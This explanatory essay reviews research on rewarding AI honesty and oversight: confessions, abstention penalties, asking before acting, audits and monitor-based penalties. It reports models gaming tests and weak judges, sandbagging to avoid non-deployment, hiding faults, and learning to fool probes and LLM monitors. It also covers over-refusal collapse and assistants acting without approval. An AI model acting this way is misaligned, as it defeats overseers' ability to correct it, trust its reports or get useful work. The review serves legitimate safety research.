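OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards the report separately and needs no ground truth. The agent first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a second output, called a confession, which has three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
2. an assessment of whether it followed each one;
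3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers used this procedure in 25% of training.

Suppose the forum agent submits its quick patch and receives its usual reward of 0.95. When asked for a confession, it reports that the export works but that private threads may no longer be private, and names the file that led it to think so. The judge opens the file, sees the problem and rewards the confession. The agent keeps its 0.95 for the patch, so it has a reason to admit the leak but still none to write the thorough patch.

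In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why an imperfect judge might be good enough. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true confession and d the probability that it accepts a false one. Honesty earns more reward if v > d. On a hard coding task, an agent might have a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more. Once it has cheated, however, it can easily show how. If the judge accepts half of all false confessions, honesty still earns more as long as the judge accepts more than half of the true ones.

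This is plausible because an admission tells the judge where to look, and checking one named fault is easier than searching a whole patch. But the judge may also find it hard to reject a denial. If the forum agent reports no problems, a judge who has never seen the second file might accept the report 95% of the time. Admitting the fault would then earn more reward than denying it only if the judge accepted true admissions more than 95% of the time.

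In one task from *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a small model inspects a Python program. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward of r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check. On a buggy program, the honest answer earns pr on average, where p is the chance that the model's input works, so the rewards should favor honesty when pr/b is above 1. If r and b are equal, they favor falsely answering "correct" unless the model's inputs always work.

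The prediction held up well across seven settings, including logic puzzles and mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Just below the threshold, some runs stayed honest because the model learned to produce better evidence before bluffing became its usual behavior.

However, giving a much larger reward for proven faults had a drawback. When pr/b was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though false alarms were never rewarded. Training on the buggy programs had made the models more likely to answer "buggy" for any program. These models were judging programs they were given, not their own finished work, but an overseer who gives a model extra reward for admitting faults in its work could face the same problem.

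### How well confession training works

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones where the model broke no instruction, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

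In another experiment, the researchers used a weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. One prompt asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whatever their real length. The judge became worse at detecting wrong answers as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the word counts.

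This supports the claim that a judge too weak to score the work can still score a confession. But it is a favourable case, because anyone can check an admission about sentence length by counting, while the developer might need some time to confirm that a permission check protects private threads.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

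Results appeared to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. They regard these cases as borderline. But the missing reason matters a great deal to an overseer, because without it deliberate underperformance looks like ordinary error.

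Better confessions don't necessarily mean a more honest model. A model that checks its answer more carefully, or lists more possible faults, will also mention more of the real ones. A clearer test would train a model that already lies about its behaviour.

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran a similar test with a different method, self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the assistant gave a wrong answer half the time and then, when asked, said truthfully whether it had. They then gave the model a secret objective and questioned it. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when questioning catches every real case without false alarms. The original model lied and scored 0, while the trained one scored 0.98.

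The method also makes the model less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested a version of it on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The trained model got 48% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the original. When the researchers instead trained the model to admit its own natural mistakes, the error rate was only 11%, but the honesty carried over poorly to new situations. When told to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, this second model was barely better than the original at admitting wrong answers without also disowning right ones.

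These results come from one model and mostly from single training runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They are still relevant to OpenAI's method, which also trains a model to report on its own outputs. Good confessions in ordinary training may not predict how the model will report when it has a reason to conceal something.

A model may also confess to things it hasn't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Suppose 5 of 100 patches leak, and an agent confesses to all five and to 20% of the sound ones. The developer would receive 24 confessions, 19 of them false.

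### What confessions miss

OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but a model can't confess to faults it doesn't recognise.

The format of the report also matters. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the questions it is asked but leave out things nobody thought to ask about. The forum agent could report a privacy violation only if it had included privacy among the implicit requirements of an export fix. A model's written reasoning can be more useful here because it isn't confined to a list of objectives. When Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor confessions instead of the reasoning, the monitor often did worse, although confessions helped in some tests. Most of the tests asked what had influenced an answer, whereas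 confessions are designed to report wrongdoing. Confessions also worked when the model had produced no written reasoning.

A confession also comes after the work is finished. If the developer reads it before merging the patch, she can still prevent the leak. But if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a database, the confession can only help her limit the damage.

OpenAI described the original work as a small-scale proof of concept. The judge needs no ground truth, so Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all the environments OpenAI uses to train its production models, instead of relying on special honesty datasets.

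### Using admissions against the agent

The developer will want to act on what she learns, which could give the agent a reason to hide its faults again. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because such training favours agents that hide their misbehaviour as well as agents that behave well.

Suppose training sums the rewards for the patch and the report. A truthful report earns 0.90 on average, and the developer deducts 0.30 whenever the agent admits a fault.

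| Patch and report | Total without the deduction | Total with the deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick patch, admits the leak | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| Thorough patch, truthful report | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Quick patch, denial that deceives the judge 50% of the time | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Quick patch, denial that deceives the judge 85% of the time | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Without a deduction for admitting the leak, the agent earns the most by writing the quick patch and admitting it. With the deduction, if the judge believes false denials half the time, the agent earns the most by writing the thorough patch, as the developer wanted. If the judge believes them 85% of the time, the agent earns the most by writing the quick patch and denying the leak. Penalising admissions is therefore safest when the judge can catch most false denials, which is also when the developer least needs a confession.

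OpenAI's method avoids the deduction by rewarding the work and the report separately. Both still come from the same network, so training one can affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates them further by putting an honest persona in a small set of added weights. Developers switch these weights off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the model does its tasks.

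Even with complete separation, training would indirectly favor shortcuts the agent doesn't confess to. Suppose the agent confesses to 90 of 100 different shortcuts, and the developer adds tests that make those 90 fail. No confession has lowered the agent's reward for the work it described, but only the ten unconfessed shortcuts still earn reward, so further training will reinforce them.

Some evidence suggests that developers can penalise an agent for triggering a warning signal without making the signal unreliable. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised a coding agent when a classifier detected signs of cheating in its internal states. Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the classifier remained accurate. But an agent can change what it writes in a confession more directly than its internal states, so the result may not apply to confessions.

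A model might also withhold an admission because it expects to be penalized for it later. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers gave a late training checkpoint from the o3 family different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. Its willingness to break promises or falsify figures depended heavily on those beliefs, and it broke promises only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The study did not test confessions, but if a model this sensitive to its grader expected a later penalty for admitting a fault, a separate reward for honesty might not be enough to make it confess.

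## Rewarding a system for declining, or for asking before it acts

A confession can't prevent harm the agent has already done. The overseer could instead reward the agent for declining tasks it will probably get wrong, or for asking before it takes a risky step.

### The penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a right answer, gets nothing for declining and loses L points for a wrong answer. If it has a probability p of being right, answering earns

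p − L(1 − p)

on average. This beats declining only if p is above L/(1 + L). An overseer who wants answers only when the agent's confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. An agent that is 80% sure can expect to earn 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 by answering. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so it should decline.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this rule for the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. Ordinary scoring sets L to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know", and the other gives partial credit. Developers choose data and training methods partly by such scores, so the incentive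 to guess also affects how they train models.

They also want each question to state its threshold, because the harm from a mistake depends on the user and the task, and a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty unless the penalty is given. *TIAR* (2026), which itself rewards abstention differently, describes a similar training scheme by Wu et al. in which the user states a risk level t and declining earns 2t − 1. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn −1, answering again has a higher expected reward than declining only when the agent's confidence is above t.

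The rule needs ground truth as much as the Brier rule does. With a penalty of 3, the forum agent's options compare as follows:

| Option | Average reward if the developer learns the truth | Average reward if her approval counts as the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick patch | −1.80 | 0.80 |
| Thorough patch | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Declines | 0 | 0 |

When her approval decides the outcome, the penalty increases the quick patch's lead over the thorough one from 0.10 to 0.40, because the agent now loses 3 points whenever she wrongly rejects good work.

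### Telling models the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a precaution against errors, the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

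Ordinary scoring counts a declined question as a failure, so the precaution lowered every model's score. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a reward for declining equivalent to a penalty of 1, the precaution raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who goes by the score would therefore reject the precaution under ordinary scoring, even though it reduces errors, but adopt it under the stated penalty.

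The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. The researchers had told the models about the penalty but had not trained them on it.

### Needless refusals

A penalty that is too high makes the agent decline useful work. Suppose a bad patch does three times as much harm as a good patch does good, but a nervous developer sets the penalty at 30 instead of 3. The threshold for submitting rises to 30/31, or about 97%. The forum agent then declines to submit even the thorough patch, which it rates as 95% likely to be good. The export stays broken, although submitting that patch had an expected value of 0.80 at the correct penalty.

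A higher penalty can compensate for an agent that overstates its confidence by a steady amount, but not for one that is poor at telling good work from bad. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' ratings barely separated working patches from broken ones. With such an agent, any penalty that stops most of the bad patches will also stop most of the good ones.

How often a model declines can depend heavily on the exact reward for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with different rewards for "I don't know". When declining earned −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B almost never declined and answered about half the questions correctly. When declining earned 0.3, it declined every question. At 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41.0% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5%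 to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer right answers.

Training can push an agent into refusing everything even when right answers earn more than refusals. Suppose right answers earn 1, refusals 0 and wrong answers −1, and eight attempts at a hard question produce six wrong answers and two refusals. The refusals beat the average of −0.75, so they become more likely. The habit can spread to questions the agent could have answered. Once all eight attempts are refusals, they all earn the same, so training no longer pushes the agent to answer. *KARL* (2026) observed this kind of collapse early in training with these rewards, and found that groups of attempts containing only wrong answers and refusals had the most influence on how the model learned to decline.

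*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The penalty determines which behaviour would receive the most reward, but training may never reach that behaviour. The paper's proposed remedy is close to Damani and colleagues' reward, which scores the system's stated confidence as well as its answer.

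Another remedy is to vary the reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for answers, first estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly. Declining earns 1 − p, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. If p is 80%, declining earns 0.2 and trying earns 0.8 on average, while if p is 10%, declining earns 0.9 and trying earns 0.1 on average. The method also lowers the reward for declining during training if the model starts to collapse.

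*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. By the formula, this sets the threshold at 100%, so an agent that only maximised reward would have no reason to answer unless it was certain. But a moderate penalty for diverging from the original model discouraged needless changes. Qwen3-8B still answered most of the questions it could answer, and declined mainly where it would have been wrong.

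The opposite failure occurred in the medical study, where the models said "I don't know" to open-ended questions so rarely before training that there were almost no refusals to reinforce.

### A warning that the operator believes

An agent that declines leaves the job undone, but one that asks first may still get a good action approved. Tong's oversight game shows when asking helps. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound. The operator can't see this and knows only that there is a 30% chance of a fault. Only she knows how she weighs speed against safety.

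If the bracket is sound, the fast retrieval is worth 430 to her on average. If the bracket is faulty, the load will probably fall and the retrieval is worth −840. Without further information she expects

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49,

so she would let the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a fault was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

The robot can act at once, which gives her no chance to intervene, or it can ask, which loses the team 100. If she treats the question as routine, she still thinks the chance of a fault is 30% and says yes, so asking loses 100 and changes nothing. The robot's best choice is then to act without asking, even when it knows that the bracket is about to give way.

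Now suppose that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, and the operator knows this. A question raises her estimate from 30% to 100% and she stops the retrieval, so the team loses 100 instead of 840. The robot can't be sure that she will stop it. In the example there is a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would want the retrieval anyway, and then the question wastes 100. Compared with never asking, the team's expected payoff rises by

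0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

Asking about a known fault is worthwhile if the chance that she would act on it is above 100/840, or about 12%. Her initial 30% doesn't matter here, because she learns about the fault from the question. If the robot asked before every retrieval, she would learn nothing from its questions and would again approve the dangerous retrievals.

Over repeated rounds she can also learn from results. A load falls in 90% of retrievals from a faulty bracket and never from a sound one, so a single accident convinces her. Where outcomes are less clear, the expected number of rounds before she starts to intervene is roughly D/η, where D is the distance in log-odds between her belief and the 34% threshold, and η is the average amount of evidence in each outcome. D is only about 0.18 here, but if each outcome carried 0.02 units of evidence, she would still need about nine rounds.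 The forum developer might never learn this way, because if nobody notices that private threads have leaked, the outcomes contain no evidence and η is zero.

The robot can speed up the operator's learning by asking even when it expects her to say yes. Tong considers an operator whose response lags by one round. The first dangerous retrieval still goes ahead, but she then knows about the fault, and if she is the type who would want to stop the robot, she does so whenever it asks again. This policy beats never asking if the chance that she is that type exceeds 12% divided by the weight the team gives to each following round. With a weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%. She can learn about the fault from one question only because she already knows that the robot asks solely about faulty brackets. The game leaves out how she comes to know that, which may be the hardest part of building trust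 in a real system.

### When a helpful system does better by not waiting

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the human has better information than the AI assistant because only she knows her payoff from an action. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait while she decides whether to allow the action, and it receives the same payoff she does. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once earns 2 on average, while waiting earns 5, because she blocks the action when it is bad. If she is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never does worse by waiting.

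*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the assistant private information as well. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0.

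| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 from saying yes, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have blocked although it was worth 3 to her. So even an assistant with no goals of its own may do better by acting without a rational human's approval.

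Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the user sees only the first digit, the assistant's best policy is always to wait. If she sees the whole number, its best policy is to wait with only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message can also reduce how often it waits. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

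Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so avoiding human control may be undesirable even when it maximises the payoff. They also don't account for the demands on the human's attention. In practice, a developer with a queue of patches can't answer every question, which gives even a well-meaning agent another reason not to ask.

### When the agent earns its reward by finishing

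In all of these games, the AI system and the human share a payoff. That stops being true when the system is rewarded for finishing tasks. If the warehouse robot earns 1 for each retrieval it carries out and 0 for each one the operator stops, asking first can only reduce its reward, so it learns not to ask.

A flat bonus for asking doesn't fix this. If asking earns more than 1, the robot asks about every bracket, and if it earns less, the robot asks only when it expects the operator to say yes anyway. In both cases the robot's choice doesn't depend on whether the bracket is faulty, so the operator learns nothing about the bracket from being asked and has no reason to heed the question.

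The reward has to depend on the bracket's condition. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a retrieval without an accident, 0 if the load falls, and 0.5 for stopping to ask, whatever the operator then decides. The robot acts if the bracket is sound, which earns it 1, and asks if the bracket is faulty, because acting would earn only 0.1 on average. This is the same scheme as the reward for declining, with a threshold of 0.5, and it makes the robot's questions informative without requiring it to care about the operator. The scheme works because anyone can see whether the load has fallen.

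### Adjusting caution to observed harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't rely on the agent to decline or ask. A controller chooses between the agent's proposals and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Each action a has a score U(a), which reflects the agent's own preferences. Several weaker overseers also score it, and a penalty Δ(a) adds up how far each overseer's score differs from the score that overseer gave the default. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

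U(a) − λΔ(a).

After each round it adjusts its level of caution, λ:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ has no net change when one action in 20 does harm.

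The method guarantees a limit on the rate of harm, even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ starts at zero, the rate after n rounds exceeds α by at most (λ_max/η + 1)/n, where λ_max is the level at which the controller always picks the default. If λ_max is 3, the excess is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 rounds. The guarantee requires that the default does no harm, that at least one overseer scores each alternative differently from the default, and that the controller finds out whether harm occurred. A limited delay in finding out adds only a temporary error.

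Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with small, medium and large effort budgets. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the large-budget patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing it and four random files from the project. The small-budget patch was the default.

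| Rule for choosing the patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Controller, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Controller, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Controller, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the large-budget patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller stayed close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. A developer who ignored them and chose at random, taking the large-budget patch 9% of the time and the default otherwise, would also get flaws in 5% of cases and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The controller beat this kind of random choice by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points at every target the researchers reported. Its results came mostly from the feedback about actual harm, and reviewers who saw four random files could rarely tell which thorough patches were safe.

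The method looked better on a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with labels for unethical actions. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent's reward in the game stayed about the same. A target of 5% reduced violations to 6.2% but cut the reward from 54.0 to 39.5.

Overman and Bayati note that controlling an average rate of harm is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes. A more basic problem arises when overseers can't see the flaws. In the programming test, the researchers had planted the flaws, so the controller received feedback on every one it let through. On the forum, if nobody notices the exposed threads, the controller records the patch as harmless and lowers λ, which makes it more likely to accept the next patch that leaks.

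## Checking a sample of the work and penalising what is found

If a developer can't examine every patch closely, she can examine a few and heavily penalise any fault she finds. This is an audit, a resource-intensive check that the overseer runs on only some outputs and that comes closer to ground truth than her usual evaluation.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose bad work gains the agent G if the overseer misses the fault. She catches it with probability p, and the agent then loses L instead of gaining G. Bad work earns

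(1 − p)G − pL

on average, which is negative if L is greater than G(1 − p)/p. If she catches half of all bad work, the penalty only has to exceed G. If she catches one case in 1,000, it has to exceed 999G.

The forum agent's quick patch scores 0.10 more than the thorough one. Suppose the developer runs her evening-long test on one patch in 100, chosen at random, and the test finds every leak. The agent estimates that the quick patch has a 70% chance of leaking and the thorough patch 5%, so it expects a 0.70% chance of a penalty for the quick patch and 0.05% for the thorough one. A penalty above 0.10/0.0065, or about 15 points, makes the thorough patch the better choice for the agent. If the test finds only half the leaks, the penalty has to be twice as large. If it finds none, because the developer never thinks of exporting a private thread, no penalty is large enough. A heavy penalty could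 also do harm by drawing effort towards the faults that audits find, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem.

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive while raising a fine costs the state little, so the state can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. Robert Townsend's 1979 model of "costly state verification" covers when to inspect. A borrower knows how his business has done, but the lender has to pay to find out. In the best contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower says he can't pay it.

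William Saunders applied the idea to informed oversight in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. In his example, an agent has to write an original analysis using a library that is too large for the overseer to search. She compares the analysis with a few books picked at random. If she finds copying, she deducts a penalty inversely proportional to her chance of finding it, so that any copying the agent knows about has a negative expected reward. For other kinds of deception, she could inspect random parts of the agent's memory, or read random strings of text in case one explains how the agent is deceiving her. Nearly all the strings would be gibberish, but Saunders warns that a few might persuade her that harmless work is forbidden.

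A fixed penalty distorts the choices of an agent that isn't sure whether its work breaks the rule. Suppose an essay on Shakespeare might accidentally repeat ten books in the library, while an essay on an obscure blog post might repeat only one. If the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking each book and the penalty is 1,000G, the expected penalty for an accidental repetition is about 10G for the Shakespeare essay and G for the blog post essay. The agent may therefore write about the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more useful. It also has a reason to prefer work whose faults, if any, would be hard to find.

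Saunders proposes making each penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detecting that particular fault, here about 100G for Shakespeare and 1,000G for the blog post. The expected penalty then depends only on how likely the work is to break the rule. The overseer will rarely know the chances of detection exactly, but Saunders shows that a cautious underestimate still deters an agent from knowingly breaking the rule.

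### Whether the agent ever meets the penalty

The threat of a fine can deter people who have never paid one, but a network in training learns only from the rewards it receives, so it is unlikely to learn from rare penalties. If G is the gain from bad work and p is the chance of catching it, the reward for bad work at the break-even penalty has a standard deviation of G√((1 − p)/p), which grows as p falls.

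| Chance of catching bad work | Break-even penalty | Standard deviation of reward | Chance that 100 bad outputs all escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 9G | 3G | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 99G | 10G | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999G | 32G | 90% |

Until the agent receives its first penalty, every bad output earns G, so training reinforces bad outputs. If the reward for a bad output has a standard deviation of 32G, the agent would need about 100,000 bad outputs to estimate their average reward to within 0.1G. At a detection rate of 1 in 10, it would need about 900.

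Saunders replied that an agent could work out the expected reward without experiencing the penalty, by estimating how likely an action is to be forbidden and how likely the overseer is to catch it. The agent could ask the overseer about particular cases, and developers could train it on invented examples of plagiarism with penalties attached. But the agent might learn from these examples only that the overseer punishes the methods shown, and remain unsure about methods nobody thought to include.

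Some evidence suggests that models can respond to rewards they have only been told about, since the o3-family checkpoint described earlier changed its behaviour as its beliefs about its grader changed. But the model would have to believe the penalty was real and recognise a new kind of fault as one the penalty covers.

### Inspecting only after a cheap signal

Auditing at random wastes effort on work that a quick test could have settled. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) models a company that buys code from an AI provider, which may secretly use a cheaper model than the company wants. The company can compile the code at almost no cost, and can then pay an expert to review it. The contract sets out which compilation results lead to a review and how much the provider receives in each case. Payments can't be negative, so the company can withhold a bonus but can't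 fine the provider.

Inspection can use up everything the parties stand to gain. Suppose the better model costs the provider 1 more to run and produces code worth 2 to the company, while the cheaper model's code is worth nothing. Cooperation would then create a surplus of 1. But if the cheap check reveals nothing and a review costs 1, the company must spend 1 on the review and 1 on the provider's bonus, which leaves it with nothing.

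Finding the best contract can also be difficult. With ten possible results from the cheap check, there are 1,024 ways to decide which ones to inspect. In general, the problem is NP-hard even to approximate, so no efficient method is likely to exist. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, which develops the same approach, proves that the problem can be solved efficiently if the provider has only a few models, because the company then never needs to inspect more kinds of result than there are models. It can also be solved efficiently if the two checks are independent for any given model. In that case, to get the provider to use the most expensive model, the company has to pay for at most one result of the cheap check and one result of the review.

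Bentham's rule also applies to random inspection, with bonuses in place of punishments. Suppose a review costs 10 and always reveals which model the provider used. If the company reviews 10% of the work, it spends 1 on reviews on average and has to offer a bonus of 10 to cover the better model's extra cost of 1. If it reviews 0.1%, it spends 0.01 on average and has to offer a bonus of 1,000. The company can always save more by inspecting less often and offering a larger bonus, so there is no best contract. *Adaptive Contracts* describes two restrictions that each solve this problem. Either the company can't commit to an inspection rate, so it must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, or an inspection can only lower the provider's pay. Random inspection can still save money under either restriction.

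The paper uses benchmark data to test contracts without random inspection. In one test, a provider chooses among three OpenAI models to answer questions. The cheap signal is whether an answer exceeds 250 characters, and inspection means having a person compare the answer with one from GPT-4. Under the best contract, the company inspects only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one the person prefers to GPT-4's. It pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. If a preferred answer is worth $2, the company gains $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

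The other test uses data from SWE-bench. The company runs two software tests and can then pay for eight more. When the extra tests are cheap, it should run them after the code passes both initial tests. As they become more expensive, it should run them only after the code fails both, and eventually not at all. These are calculations of how a provider should respond, and no provider took part.

### Many cheap labels or a few expert ones

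*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that, with early transformative AI systems, the time available for judging each action will often matter more than the limits of human understanding. The overseer has to choose between many quick labels (the verdicts used in training) and a few careful ones. If larger models need fewer examples to learn, it may be best to buy far fewer labels than developers do today and spend much more on each.

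Suppose one patch in ten leaks, and the developer has 10,000 minutes to estimate how common leaks are. A quick review takes one minute, finds 40% of leaks and never raises a false alarm. A thorough test takes 100 minutes and finds them all.

| How she spends the time | Typical error in her estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 quick reviews | 6 percentage points |
| 100 thorough tests | 3.0 points |
| 910 quick reviews, and both checks on 90 other patches | 2.6 points |

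More quick reviews wouldn't help, because they all miss the same 60% of leaks. The mixed plan works best because she can use the thorough tests to measure how much the quick reviews miss and correct for it. Relying on quick reviews would be even worse in training, because the agent would learn to write patches with leaks that the reviews miss. A few trusted labels may be enough to prevent this, as they were when Rentschler and Roberts gave the grader correct answers for 1% of the prompts.

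The eventual outcome is often the most reliable label, but it may arrive too late. An agent waiting for someone to review a risky action can't continue working, and training on a model's current outputs works less well when labels are delayed. If a leak is discovered after a year, the network that wrote the patch has changed many times since. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with paying the people who label training data. The finished model's performance is a late and noisy measure of their work, and it mixes the efforts of many people. The forum developer could make better use of late outcomes by finding which of her past approvals were mistakes and retraining the reward model on them.

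### Penalising what a monitor flags

An automatic monitor can check every output, so penalties don't have to be rare. But the agent can then learn from the monitor's mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. The model earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 for passing the tests.

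One type of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a larger language model acting as a judge. The researchers tried three ways of dealing with suspicious outputs:

- deducting points in proportion to the monitor's suspicion;
- deducting a fixed amount when suspicion passed a threshold;
- dropping flagged outputs from training.

With the basic fixed penalty, most runs still ended in cheating. The researchers compared these monitors with artificial ones that gave the correct verdict except for errors introduced at random. Against an artificial monitor with 90% accuracy, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. An agent can't exploit random errors because they have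 no pattern, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating each time. The p in the deterrence condition is therefore the chance of catching the method the agent settles on, which can be far below the monitor's average chance of catching cheating.

Models trained against the probe first found ways of cheating that it already missed. Later, their internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Models trained against the judge made their cheating look legitimate. They added explanations after the code in 29% of their hacks, compared with 5% without a monitor, and printed labelled test cases in 21%, also up from 5%. Some programs simply printed "All tests passed!" In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

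A stronger penalty was not always better. Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating, and the models didn't need to evade the monitor. Larger penalties reduced cheating but also strengthened the training incentive to evade. When the penalty was proportional to suspicion and had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs stopped the models from changing their internal activity to fool the probe, but they could still use hacks the probe had missed from the start. Dropping flagged outputs gave no benefit with the judge.

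More capable judges held up better in training, although all had been about equally accurate beforehand. Easier problems also helped, because honest attempts succeeded more often. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

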